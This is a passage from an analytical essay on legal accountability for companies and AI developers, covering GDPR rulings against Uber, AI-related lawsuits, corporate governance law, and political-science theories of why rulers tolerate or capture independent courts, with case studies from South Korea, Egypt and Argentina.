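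Courts can review the use of a vendor's software when a public programme relies on it. Katyal describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a vendor began using a proprietary algorithm. A court agreed that this denied her due process, because nobody had told her which factors counted or given reasons specific to her. She could not have made that argument against a private insurer that used the same algorithm to set benefits in its own policies.

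### Uber and the right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to companies as well as governments. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company relying on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. European regulators do not count "a token review" as human involvement.

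Uber drivers first used Article 22 in the Dutch courts, because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. Drivers from Britain and Portugal said that Uber had closed their accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a district court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed that decision. It found that human involvement in several of the closures was little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain them. Six months later a judge found that Uber had still not given two drivers a proper explanation, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

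Other drivers went to a regulator. In 2020 a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers to CNIL, the French data protection authority, which worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers it flagged for possible fraud, for example because they seemed to take detours to inflate fares. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how the system worked.

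The GDPR caps fines at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum fine was roughly €1.78 billion, and its actual fine was about 1.85% of turnover.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate and disputes some of the facts behind it. It told Reuters (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud, so it is a poor guide to how many people lost income. The dispute over permanent deactivations matters more, because Article 22 does not apply if a person really made the decision. The Amsterdam judges have already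 shown that they will examine what human reviewers did, not just whether there were any.

Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) confirmed in November that Uber has appealed. Dutch law normally requires a company to file an objection with the authority before going to a district court, and suspends the fine in the meantime. The final appeal would go to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division, which long upheld the childcare clawbacks. Uber is still contesting fines from 2023 and 2024 that arose from the same French complaint.

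Regulators often fail to collect the fines they announce. An analysis from May 2026, cited by PPC Land, found that companies were challenging, or courts had annulled, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines. A Rome court annulled a €15 million fine against OpenAI on jurisdictional grounds, and a Luxembourg court sent Amazon's €746 million fine back to the regulator. Some of those fines may have been unjustified. But a company of Uber's size can easily afford an appeal that lasts several years, and the drivers receive nothing from the fine even if Uber loses. A Swiss group that helped them obtain their data is preparing a separate class action for compensation.

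### Discrimination and defective products

Discrimination law lets a claimant challenge the results of a system without first proving how it works. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. They all rejected him, in one case within an hour in the middle of the night. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the screening to its software. In May 2025 she let Mobley's age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40 nationwide. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Mobley still has to prove that the software discriminates.

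Product liability law covers physical and psychological harm. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the company's chatbots, killed himself. The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

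A revised EU directive will soon make it easier for claimants to prove that software is defective. It classifies software as a product, and member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. If a case is so technical that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect, the judge can presume one, provided that the claimant shows it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. In the Horizon prosecutions, by contrast, courts presumed that the software was working correctly.

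### Musk v. OpenAI and the attorneys general

These claims begin after a system has harmed someone. Charity law has let judges and state officials examine how an AI developer governs itself.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and added a for-profit arm in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

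Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and contributed $38 million, sued the company in August 2024. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which would legally bind OpenAI to its original purpose, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, had breached that trust. He wanted $150 billion redirected to charity and the for-profit structure dismantled, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

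Musk first asked for an injunction to stop the restructuring while the case continued. He and his AI company, xAI, also accused OpenAI of telling investors not to fund its rivals. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction in March 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) shows that the evidence about investors was thin. That evidence consisted mainly of three news articles, xAI could not produce a statement from a single investor, and xAI had itself raised more than $11 billion. But Gonzalez Rogers offered an early trial on the core claims because of the public interest in them. Only two of Musk's 26 claims went to that trial (Fortune, 2026), and the judge left claims about competition for a later phase.

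The trial lasted three weeks and covered OpenAI's founding, the board's attempt to fire Altman in 2023 and Brockman's personal journal. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jurors "didn't make it past the first question on the verdict form", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that they found any harm to Musk had occurred before the legal cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, so no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose.

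Musk promised to appeal. A party usually has to wait until the whole case ends, and claims about competition remain, so he asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims. As of August 2026 she had not done so and he had not filed an appeal, according to Mondaq's Chinese-language account, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. She has also appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of everything still undecided. An appeal would be hard to win because she described the evidence for the jury's finding as substantial, and higher courts seldom overturn findings of fact. xAI's July appeal against OpenAI concerns a separate dispute over trade secrets.

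The attorneys general of California and Delaware achieved more without a trial. They represent the public's interest in charitable assets, so they do not have to show that they donated, and California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. Musk tried and failed to bring California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, into the case on his side. Both offices instead investigated OpenAI's restructuring and negotiated conditions before agreeing not to oppose it. The conditions require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when making safety and security decisions, and they allow a committee of the nonprofit to halt the release of a model.

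No judge could have imposed such detailed terms in Musk's case. But enforcing them depends on elected officials, and the public can't easily tell whether the committee uses its power. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise.

### The business judgment rule

Suppose OpenAI's safety team asks for five more weeks to test a model, but the directors release it immediately because a competitor is about to launch. If a shareholder sues, the court will apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, judges presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless the shareholder disproves one of these points or shows that the directors had a personal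 conflict of interest, the judge does not consider whether waiting would have been wiser. Directors do not usually have such a conflict just because they own shares and profit along with other shareholders.

The rule exists because judges see decisions only after they have gone wrong. Directors who feared personal ruin over every failed decision would take too few risks for shareholders, who can spread their own risk across many companies. This justification is weaker for AI safety, because the worst losses may fall on people who never bought shares and so cannot bring this kind of claim. When shareholders do win, the directors or their insurers normally pay the company, not the victims.

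Directors have a separate duty to try to monitor serious risks. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for overseeing food safety. Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX crashes and settled it for $237.5 million. An AI developer's board that never discussed safety would be vulnerable to the same kind of claim. A board that received regular reports and then accepted the risk probably would not be, since the duty requires only a good-faith effort to oversee the company.

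OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, but only shareholders who together own at least 2% of it can sue to enforce the requirement that it balance profit with its public purpose. At the company's $500 billion valuation in October 2025, that meant $10 billion worth of shares. If OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, the threshold will fall to $2 million.

Legislation can make safety decisions reviewable in court, because directors have no discretion to break the law knowingly. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A court can check whether a company followed its framework without deciding how much risk is acceptable, although being held to their frameworks gives companies a reason to promise little in them.

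### How EU courts review fines under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act provides for larger penalties and gives judges more control over them. National authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for using AI in a prohibited way. Companies challenge those fines in national courts. The European Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude, and can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million.

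A company can challenge a Commission fine in the EU's General Court, normally within about two months, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. EU law gives the judges "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, so they can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. They are more cautious when reviewing whether the company broke the rules. When the Commission has made a complex technical assessment, they generally look for clear errors, but they also check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion.

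The Commission's power to fine these developers began only on 2 August 2026, so competition law is the best guide to how courts will review such fines. In 2009 the Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion for giving computer makers improper discounts. The General Court upheld the fine, the Court of Justice sent the case back, and the General Court then annulled most of the decision. The Court of Justice confirmed that result in October 2024, 15 years after the fine. The judges found gaps in the Commission's economic analysis, which is a good argument for thorough review. But an AI model is likely to be obsolete long before a case that long is over.

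### When companies sue to stop an AI law

Companies can also challenge the rules themselves in court. In 2024 California passed a law requiring large platforms to block or label deceptive AI-generated content about elections. Musk's social network X sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck the requirement down because a federal statute protects platforms from most liability for what their users post.

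xAI did less well against a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It sued in December 2025, days before the law took effect, arguing that the disclosure would expose trade secrets and force it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That decision does not settle whether the law is valid, but it means that xAI has to comply in the meantime.

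Such lawsuits can delay useful regulation, and a well-funded company can bring one against every state that legislates. They are still ordinary litigation, and a company that wins because an independent judge agrees with it has not captured the court. Legislatures do pass laws that violate the Constitution, and Anthropic used the same right to sue the government when it challenged the Pentagon.

### Arbitration, choice of court and frequent litigants

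A company can keep many disputes away from judges through its contracts. An arbitration clause sends a dispute to a private decision-maker, usually without a public hearing or a published ruling. Many clauses also bar customers or workers from bringing class actions. The US Supreme Court upheld such bans for consumers in 2011 and for employees in 2018. OpenAI's standard terms for American users include both an arbitration clause and a class action ban, though new users can opt out within 30 days.

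Defenders of arbitration say it can be faster and cheaper than court, which may be true for someone with a modest claim. But much depends on the contract's terms, as two disputes involving Uber show. Uber's contract required David Heller, a food delivery driver in Ontario, to arbitrate in the Netherlands and pay US$14,500 upfront, most of what he earned in a year. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce the clause. In the United States, tens of thousands of Uber drivers filed individual arbitration claims at once. Uber's US contract made the company responsible for most of the fees, and in 2019 it agreed to pay at least $146 million to settle most of the claims.

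Arbitration avoids courts without capturing them, but the arbitrators themselves may be captured. They need future appointments, and a large employer can offer many. A judge on a fixed salary does not face the same temptation. The labour scholar Alexander Colvin studied almost 4,000 American employment arbitrations and found in 2011 that employees won about 21% of those that reached a decision. They won less often when the arbitrator had worked with the same employer before. This does not prove favouritism, because large employers may settle their weakest cases or have better lawyers.

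Companies also choose which court hears a dispute. Since late 2024, X's terms have sent most users' claims to courts in northern Texas, although its headquarters are in another federal district. Naming one court makes the law more predictable and saves a company from defending the same claim in 50 states. Critics suspect that X expects friendlier judges there. If so, X gains an advantage, but the judges are under no obligation to the company.

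The practice comes closer to capture when a court competes for cases. Alan Albright, then the only federal judge in Waco, Texas, encouraged patent owners to sue in his court, and by 2021 he was handling about a quarter of all new American patent cases. Technology companies, which were usually the defendants, complained that his procedures favoured patent owners. In 2022 the district's chief judge began assigning new patent cases at random.

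The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that companies that litigate regularly often have an advantage, even in a neutral court. He called them "repeat players" and contrasted them with "one-shotters", who may go to court only once in their lives. Repeat players know the procedure, keep specialist lawyers and can write their contracts with future disputes in mind. They can also put getting a favourable legal rule ahead of winning any one case.

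Suppose that 1,000 people each have a similar claim worth $20,000. The first claimant stands to win $20,000, but the company could lose $20 million if her victory sets a precedent. It can therefore offer her $200,000 to settle, which she would have little reason to refuse, and wait for a weaker case to take to judgment. Over time, the published rulings will favour the company even if every judge is honest. Whatever Character Technologies' reasons for settling with Garcia, the settlement had this kind of effect on the law, because her claim ended without a verdict that other parents could use.

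Galanter did not think this imbalance required corruption, and settling a claim is not capture. Class actions, specialist campaign groups and regulators reduce the imbalance because they litigate repeatedly too. A contract that bans class actions therefore does more damage than one that only requires claims to be heard in a distant court.

### Delaware's SB 21

Galanter also observed that repeat players can lobby to change the rules. Delaware earns more than a quarter of its state revenue from incorporating companies, so a company that threatens to leave has unusual influence there.

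In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. She found that he controlled the company for the purposes of that deal, though he owned only about 22% of Tesla, and that the board had not negotiated properly with him. Musk urged other businesses to leave the state, and Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas. A year after the ruling, news outlets reported that Meta was considering leaving too. Delaware's governor asked for new legislation, and lawyers from a firm that had represented Musk and Tesla helped draft it. The governor signed the resulting law, Senate Bill 21, in March 2025.

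| Issue | Before SB 21 | After SB 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Deal between a company and its controlling shareholder | Judges examined its fairness unless independent directors and the other shareholders had both approved it | Approval by either is usually enough, except when the controller buys out the other shareholders |
| Who counts as a controlling shareholder | Judges could look at actual influence, even with a small stake | The shareholder needs a majority, or at least a third of the votes plus managerial power |
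| Company records that shareholders can demand | Judges could order the release of emails when formal records were inadequate | Mostly minutes and other formal board documents |

The bill's supporters said that the courts had made the law unpredictable and encouraged lawsuits that mainly enriched lawyers. They had a point about the first row, since the Delaware Supreme Court had confirmed only in 2024 that all such deals needed both approvals. Opponents said that the state was rewriting its law for a few billionaires. The limit on records matters most for AI safety, because shareholders in Blue Bell and Boeing used internal company documents to show that the boards had neglected safety. Shareholders can still get minutes, but directors who know this can write them carefully.

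A shareholder in the energy company Clearway challenged the law. He argued that it took away the traditional powers of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which the state constitution protects, and that it unfairly applied to deals made before it passed. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments. The justices reasoned that the Court of Chancery could still hear the same claims, and that the legislature was entitled to change the standard for judging them.

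Delaware's courts do not meet the definition of captured courts because of SB 21. Nobody removed a judge or changed how the state appoints judges, the legislature acted in public, and a later legislature can repeal the law. The companies influenced the lawmakers. But the episode showed Delaware's judges that a ruling against a powerful shareholder can cost the state money and reduce the court's authority. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package, holding that cancelling it had been the wrong remedy. The justices gave ordinary legal reasons, and one decision cannot show whether the pressure affected them. It would be more worrying if controlling shareholders stopped losing over a series of rulings and no change in the law explained it.

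In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision even when a human could have made it. PPC Land notes that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text. The Commission presents the change as a simplification, and a legislature may reasonably narrow a right that it created. But if the change is adopted, the drivers' victory would do little for people whom companies suspend in future.

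### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created its own review body, the Oversight Board, which has heard appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram since 2020. The board is made up of outside academics, lawyers, journalists and former politicians. Meta pays for it through a trust and cannot dismiss members for decisions it dislikes. The company has promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law.

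Meta's Oversight Board has sometimes embarrassed the company. In 2021 it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's account but criticised Meta for making the suspension indefinite, a penalty its rules did not provide for. The board also publishes its reasons, is usually free for users and can apply human rights standards that a court would not impose on a private company.

Meta decided what its Oversight Board may review. The board can order the company to restore a post, but it can only make recommendations on wider policy, and it has no power over how Meta's algorithms rank content or whether the company releases an AI model. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful content. The board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily, but Meta was free to keep them.

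## Why do rulers tolerate courts that can rule against them?

Meta promised to obey its Oversight Board but kept control over what the board could review. Rulers have made similar bargains with courts. A government usually controls a court's budget and often has the votes to change its powers or its judges, so an independent court survives only if the government tolerates it. Some rulers may tolerate one out of respect for the law. Political scientists have mostly tried to explain why a selfish ruler would too.

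### Insurance against losing power

Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, compares judicial review to an insurance policy. The politicians who write a constitution don't know whether they will win the next election. A strong court will constrain them if they win, but it gives them somewhere to challenge the winners if they lose. The less confident they are of winning, the more they should want a strong court.

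As an example with invented numbers, suppose a president will lose office with probability p. An independent court makes her 4 units worse off while she is in power, because it blocks some of her policies, and 10 units better off once she is out, because it stops her successor from jailing her or banning her party. On average, she is better off with an independent court if 10p is greater than 4(1 − p), which means p must be above 4/14, or about 0.29.

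| Chance of losing office | Expected benefit, 10p | Expected cost, 4(1 − p) | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.6 | Loses 2.6 |
| 0.29 | 2.9 | 2.8 | Roughly breaks even |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | Gains 3 |

A president with an even chance of losing should therefore accept an independent court, while one with a 10% chance of losing should prefer a court she controls.

The answer depends heavily on the value of 10 assigned to protection after losing office. If losing office could mean execution, protection might be worth 40, and the threshold would fall to about 0.09. Even the president with a 10% chance of losing would then want independent judges. But the protection is worth much less if her successor can replace the judges. If the court has only an even chance of surviving the change of government, its expected value to her falls from 10 to 5 and the threshold rises to 0.44. Ginsburg accepts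 that courts can fail, just as insurers can go bankrupt, but argues that constitutions are hard to amend and courts are hard to manipulate.

The sketch also covers only one election and has one decision-maker, whereas several parties usually negotiate a constitution. It leaves out the judges' own views, though Ginsburg notes that politicians will accept a strong court more readily if they expect its judges to be loyal to them. Finally, it assumes that the court has no effect on who wins the election.

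William Landes and Richard Posner argued earlier, in 1975, that independent judges make legislation more durable, which lets politicians promise more to interest groups. Ginsburg objects that a later legislature can repeal the law anyway. He adds that if courts existed to make such promises credible, they should be strongest where one party dominates, because smaller parties would need the most reassurance there. The insurance theory predicts that courts will be weakest there, because the dominant party expects to keep winning.

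### South Korea, Taiwan and Mongolia

Ginsburg (2002), in *Constitutional Courts in New Democracies*, compares the constitutional courts of South Korea, Taiwan, Mongolia and Thailand. South Korea's fits the insurance theory best. Three factions with roughly equal support negotiated the 1987 constitution in private, and none could count on winning the presidency. They divided the nine seats on a new constitutional court equally among nominees of the president, the legislature and the chief justice, so nobody could control it. They also let citizens petition it directly. The judges regularly overturned legislation and narrowed a national security law that earlier governments had used against dissidents.

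Taiwan's constitution dates from 1947, when Chiang Kai-shek dominated the ruling Kuomintang party and was certain to become president. It gave the president the main role in choosing the Council of Grand Justices. When the justices tried to constrain the government in the 1950s, the legislature cut their jurisdiction. The justices allowed representatives elected on the Chinese mainland in the 1940s to keep their seats for decades without reelection. In 1990, as Taiwan was becoming a democracy, the justices ordered these representatives to retire. Ginsburg thinks that even then they were siding with a rising faction of the Kuomintang more than they were limiting the party's power.

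Mongolia adopted its 1992 constitution while the former communist party was still strong. The constitution let parliament reject a first ruling by the constitutional court. The court could then uphold the ruling only by a two-thirds vote of all its judges. After the opposition won the 1996 election, the court held that members of parliament could not serve in the cabinet. Parliament amended the constitution to allow it, but the court struck down the amendments. The judges stopped opposing the amendments in 2001, when the former communists were back in power with an overwhelming majority.

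These cases match the theory, but other explanations are possible. Ginsburg acknowledges that Mongolia's unusual rule probably also reflected the socialist belief that parliament should be supreme.

### When fear of losing makes rulers attack the courts

The political scientist Maria Popova argues that a ruler who might lose office has more reason to control the courts. Popova's *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Democracies* compares Ukraine and Russia in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when Ukrainian politics was becoming more competitive and Russian politics less so. On the insurance theory, Ukraine should have had the more independent judges. Popova found that Ukraine's insecure incumbents put more pressure on judges than Russia's did, because they needed favourable rulings to stay in office.

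We can see why by letting the court affect the election in the earlier illustration. Suppose that holding office is worth 20 to the president, and that judges she controls would disqualify her main rival, cutting her chance of losing from 50% to 20%. With an independent court, she gets 16 if she wins (20 minus the cost of 4) and 10 if she loses, for an average of 13. With a court she controls, she gets 20 if she wins and nothing if she loses, for an average of 16. She is now better off taking control of the court, even though her original 50% chance of losing was well above the 29% threshold.

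This is a serious problem for the insurance theory, because both theories start from a ruler's fear of defeat but reach opposite conclusions. Which one applies may depend on whether the ruler can get away with using judges to win elections. That would fit Aydın's finding in *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* that competition strengthens judicial independence in advanced democracies and weakens it in developing ones.

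### Elites who expect to be outvoted

In Ginsburg's account, politicians want protection from whoever wins the next election. *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism* (Hirschl 2004) describes established elites who want their policies to survive a longer decline in their power. Hirschl argues that political elites who are losing control of elected bodies form a coalition with economic interests and with senior judges who want more influence. Together they move important decisions to the courts, where judges are likely to share their values. Hirschl calls this hegemonic preservation, and argues that a genuine commitment to rights explains little of the worldwide growth in judicial power.

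Much of his argument rests on timing. If the horrors of the Second World War had persuaded democracies to let judges enforce rights, it is hard to see why Canada waited until 1982 and New Zealand until 1990. He also points out that Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands have protected individual freedom well with little enthusiasm for judicial review.

Hirschl developed the theory from four countries in an earlier article, *The Political Origins of Judicial Empowerment through Constitutionalization* (2000). The sequence of events is clearest in South Africa. The National Party governed for four decades without a bill of rights and came to support one as majority rule approached. The 1993 interim constitution protected property and created a constitutional court, and the African National Congress (ANC) won the first democratic election the following year.

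In 1992, Israel's parliament passed two basic laws on rights, one of them by 32 votes to 21 in a chamber of 120 members. Three years later the Supreme Court held that it could strike down statutes that conflicted with them. Hirschl attributes these changes to a secular elite, largely of European origin, that was losing ground to religious parties and to Jewish voters of Middle Eastern and North African descent.

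Canada adopted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms two years after Quebec held a referendum on sovereignty. In 1984 the Supreme Court used the Charter to strike down Quebec's limits on English-language schooling. The ruling suited a federal elite worried about separatism. New Zealand fits less well because its bill of rights gave the losing party little protection. A Labour government passed the act two months before losing the 1990 election, but judges cannot use it to overturn legislation.

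Hirschl infers motives largely from who stood to gain, and a declining elite can rarely create a powerful court alone. In South Africa, the ANC expected to win but also wanted a bill of rights, after decades in which an all-powerful parliament had passed apartheid laws. Nelson Mandela, not the outgoing government, appointed the first judges of the Constitutional Court. In 1995 they abolished the death penalty, which the old regime had used heavily. The review essay *From Democracy to Juristocracy* describes all four of Hirschl's countries as former British colonies. They shared a tradition of strong parliaments, so they may be a poor guide to countries without one.

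Insurance and hegemonic preservation can be hard to tell apart because both predict that politicians will strengthen courts before they lose power. How a country chooses its judges can help distinguish them. Parties that want insurance are likely to accept judges whom no side controls, as South Korea's factions did, while an elite that wants to preserve its policies is likely to insist on judges who share its outlook.

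### What courts do for authoritarian rulers

Neither theory easily explains why a dictator who expects to stay in power would allow an independent court. In 2002 Ginsburg wrote that "autocrats have no need for judicial review". He later took a different view with Tamir Moustafa, who studies law and politics in Egypt. *The Functions of Courts in Authoritarian Politics*, which they wrote together, describes five things that courts can do for autocrats.

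| Use | How it helps the ruler | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling opponents | Trials sideline critics in an orderly way | Brazil's military government prosecuted many opponents in cooperative courts |
| Gaining legitimacy | Courts make the regime appear to accept limits | Ferdinand Marcos kept the Philippine courts open under martial law |
| Disciplining officials and allies | Lawsuits reveal misconduct, and judges settle disputes within the regime | Mexico's ruling party let citizens challenge individual officials; a Chilean tribunal settled disputes among the armed forces |
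| Attracting investment | Judges can enforce a promise not to seize property | Egypt's constitutional court |
| Avoiding blame | Judges make unpopular changes that the ruler wants | Egyptian rulings against socialist economic policies |

Most of these benefits require judges to have some real freedom. Investors learn nothing from a court that always sides with the government, and a judge who answers to a corrupt minister will not expose him. So the ruler has to accept losing some cases, and opponents can use the same court.

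Ginsburg and Moustafa expect secure rulers to find this bargain most attractive, because better administration and higher investment take years to produce benefits. A dictator who may fall next month has more reason to seize what he can. This reverses the insurance theory, in which insecurity makes courts attractive. Davis argues in *The “Case” for Independent Courts* that the insurance theory holds even in autocracies, where rulers at greater risk of losing office tolerate independent judges because they fear reprisals afterwards. Both accounts could be true of different rulers, because a ruler who wants to discipline tax collectors needs a different kind of court from one who fears a treason trial.

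Almost every surviving court is useful to somebody, so listing a court's uses does not prove why a ruler created it. The investment argument is easier to test than the others because it also predicts where independent courts should be absent. Ginsburg and Moustafa note that rulers who live off natural resources, as in Saudi Arabia and Myanmar, have less need to reassure a wide range of investors and can do without independent courts.

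### How authoritarian rulers contain the courts they use

Rulers rarely attack judges directly, according to Ginsburg and Moustafa, because they have quieter methods. The simplest is to rely on the judges' caution. Judges who know the regime could crush them tend to press for reform at the margins and leave its central interests alone. After Marcos imposed martial law in 1972, two Philippine justices wrote that only a stronger force could challenge a government that had taken power by force, and that "no judicial dictum can prevail against it".

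Pressure on judges can also come from within the judiciary. In Chile under Augusto Pinochet, the Supreme Court was largely independent of the government, but it controlled the promotion of lower judges. Its conservative members held back those who strayed from their narrow view of the law.

Rulers can also send political cases to separate courts. In Francisco Franco's Spain, ordinary judges were fairly independent in their selection, promotion and tenure, while special tribunals dealt with many of the regime's opponents. The dictatorship could point to the ordinary courts as evidence that it respected the law.

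Rulers can also limit what people may sue about. China's administrative litigation law let citizens challenge decisions affecting their personal and property rights but did not mention freedom of speech or assembly. This helped the central government supervise local officials without inviting challenges to the Communist Party. Finally, a regime can target the lawyers and campaign groups that bring cases and defend judges under attack, which may leave even brave judges with few cases to rule on.

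The more judges defer on matters the ruler cares about, the more independence he can safely give them on everything else. An observer who looks only at how a government treats its judges can therefore misjudge how independent they are.

### Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court

Gamal Abdel Nasser, who ruled Egypt until 1970, nationalised much of the economy and dismissed more than a hundred judges in 1969. His successor, Anwar Sadat, wanted private investment, but investors had good reason to fear that the state would take their property again. In *Law versus the State*, Moustafa (2003) argues that the regime created the Supreme Constitutional Court in 1979 mainly to reassure them. The government could not dismiss the court's justices, and the court had a large say in choosing new ones.

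At first the arrangement worked well for the regime. The court ordered compensation for owners of nationalised property. Dozens of its rulings also helped dismantle socialist policies, and the government could say it was only obeying the constitution.

Opposition parties, lawyers and human rights groups soon brought their own cases. In 1990 the court ruled that the electoral law discriminated against independent candidates, and the government had to dissolve parliament and hold new elections. In 2000 it struck down a law restricting private associations and required judges to supervise polling stations. The ruling party's official candidates won fewer than 40% of the seats in that year's parliamentary election, although the party regained its large majority when independents joined it. Brown's *A Constitutional Court in an Unconstitutional Setting* records the court's reputation as the most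 powerful in the Arab world.

Under President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's constitutional court was bold in other areas but never ruled on challenges to the emergency laws or to the transfer of civilians to military courts, the regime's main weapons against its opponents. Ginsburg and Moustafa believe this restraint helped the court survive as long as it did. Mubarak could tolerate the court because he could still send his most dangerous critics to a military one.

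Moustafa (2007) dates the government's counterattack from 1998, when Mubarak issued a decree limiting the retroactive effect of the court's rulings, which protected the treasury from large tax refunds. The authorities also arrested prominent activists, including the sociologist Saad Eddin Ibrahim, who had planned to monitor the 2000 election. In 2001 Mubarak broke with the custom of promoting the court's most senior justice and brought in an outsider, Fathi Naguib, as chief justice. As a justice ministry official, Naguib had helped draft some of the government's most restrictive laws. New justices joined the court under him, and it became much less willing to confront the government. In 2007 a constitutional amendment reduced the judges' role in supervising elections.

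Mubarak brought the court under control without abolishing it or dismissing its sitting justices. He could do so because the 1979 protections did not cover the choice of chief justice, which depended on a custom the president could ignore.

The need for investment probably explains why the regime created the court better than it explains how the justices behaved. Sadat also created it to distance himself from Nasser's failures by promising the rule of law. *Law's ideology* (2024) argues that accounts focused on the court's free-market rulings hide a rival tradition in Egyptian law, which drew on the socialist constitution and the state's duty to develop the country. Egyptian judges were therefore arguing among themselves about economic policy, not merely doing what investors or the president wanted.

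### Argentina: judges who turned on weakening governments

Argentine judges ruled against governments whose hold on power was insecure, whereas Egypt's ruler moved against the judges while he was still secure. Argentina's constitution gave Supreme Court justices permanent tenure, but new governments regularly ignored it. The military junta replaced the whole court in 1976, the elected government that followed replaced it again in 1983, and President Carlos Menem enlarged it from five justices to nine in 1990. One justice told the political scientist Gretchen Helmke that "everything is subject to appeal, thus everything is subject to impeachment" (*The Dynamics of Defection*, 2009).

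Helmke (2002), in *The Logic of Strategic Defection*, examined more than 7,500 decisions and found that these vulnerable judges obeyed the government only while it looked secure. Rulings against the government clustered near the end of weak governments, under both dictatorship and democracy. Helmke calls this strategic defection. While judges expect a government to last, they have most to fear from offending it. Once it looks likely to fall, the next government becomes the greater threat, and judges need to show some distance from the old one.

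The same pattern could have other causes. Judges may have long wanted to rule against the government and waited until it was safe, or opponents may have brought stronger cases once they sensed the government was weak. Helmke reports ruling out several alternatives, but a judge's vote alone isn't enough to tell whether the judge acted from principle or self-protection. Her explanation also assumes that judges can tell who will govern next and what that government will want. It should apply less where judges have secure tenure, since they have little to fear from either side.

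If Helmke is right, a court that a ruler controls is poor insurance. The president in the illustration controlled the court and got nothing from it after losing office. If she governed in Argentina, the judges could also start ruling against her while she was still in power and hasten her defeat.

It also means insecure judges are least likely to resist when resistance could achieve the most. They have the strongest reason to let a newly elected president with a large majority and years ahead of him change the rules in his favour, and he has the best opportunity to do so. Mongolia's judges did challenge a government with an overwhelming majority, but they had to back down.

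## How are courts captured, and what do captured courts do?

Argentina's judges turned against governments that were losing power, so a ruler who wants dependable judges has good reason to install them while he is still strong. Landau and Dixon divide the methods of capturing a court into packing, which changes who the judges are, and curbing, which reduces what the court can do. Some governments curb a hostile court first so that it cannot stop the packing, then use its powers once their own judges hold a majority.

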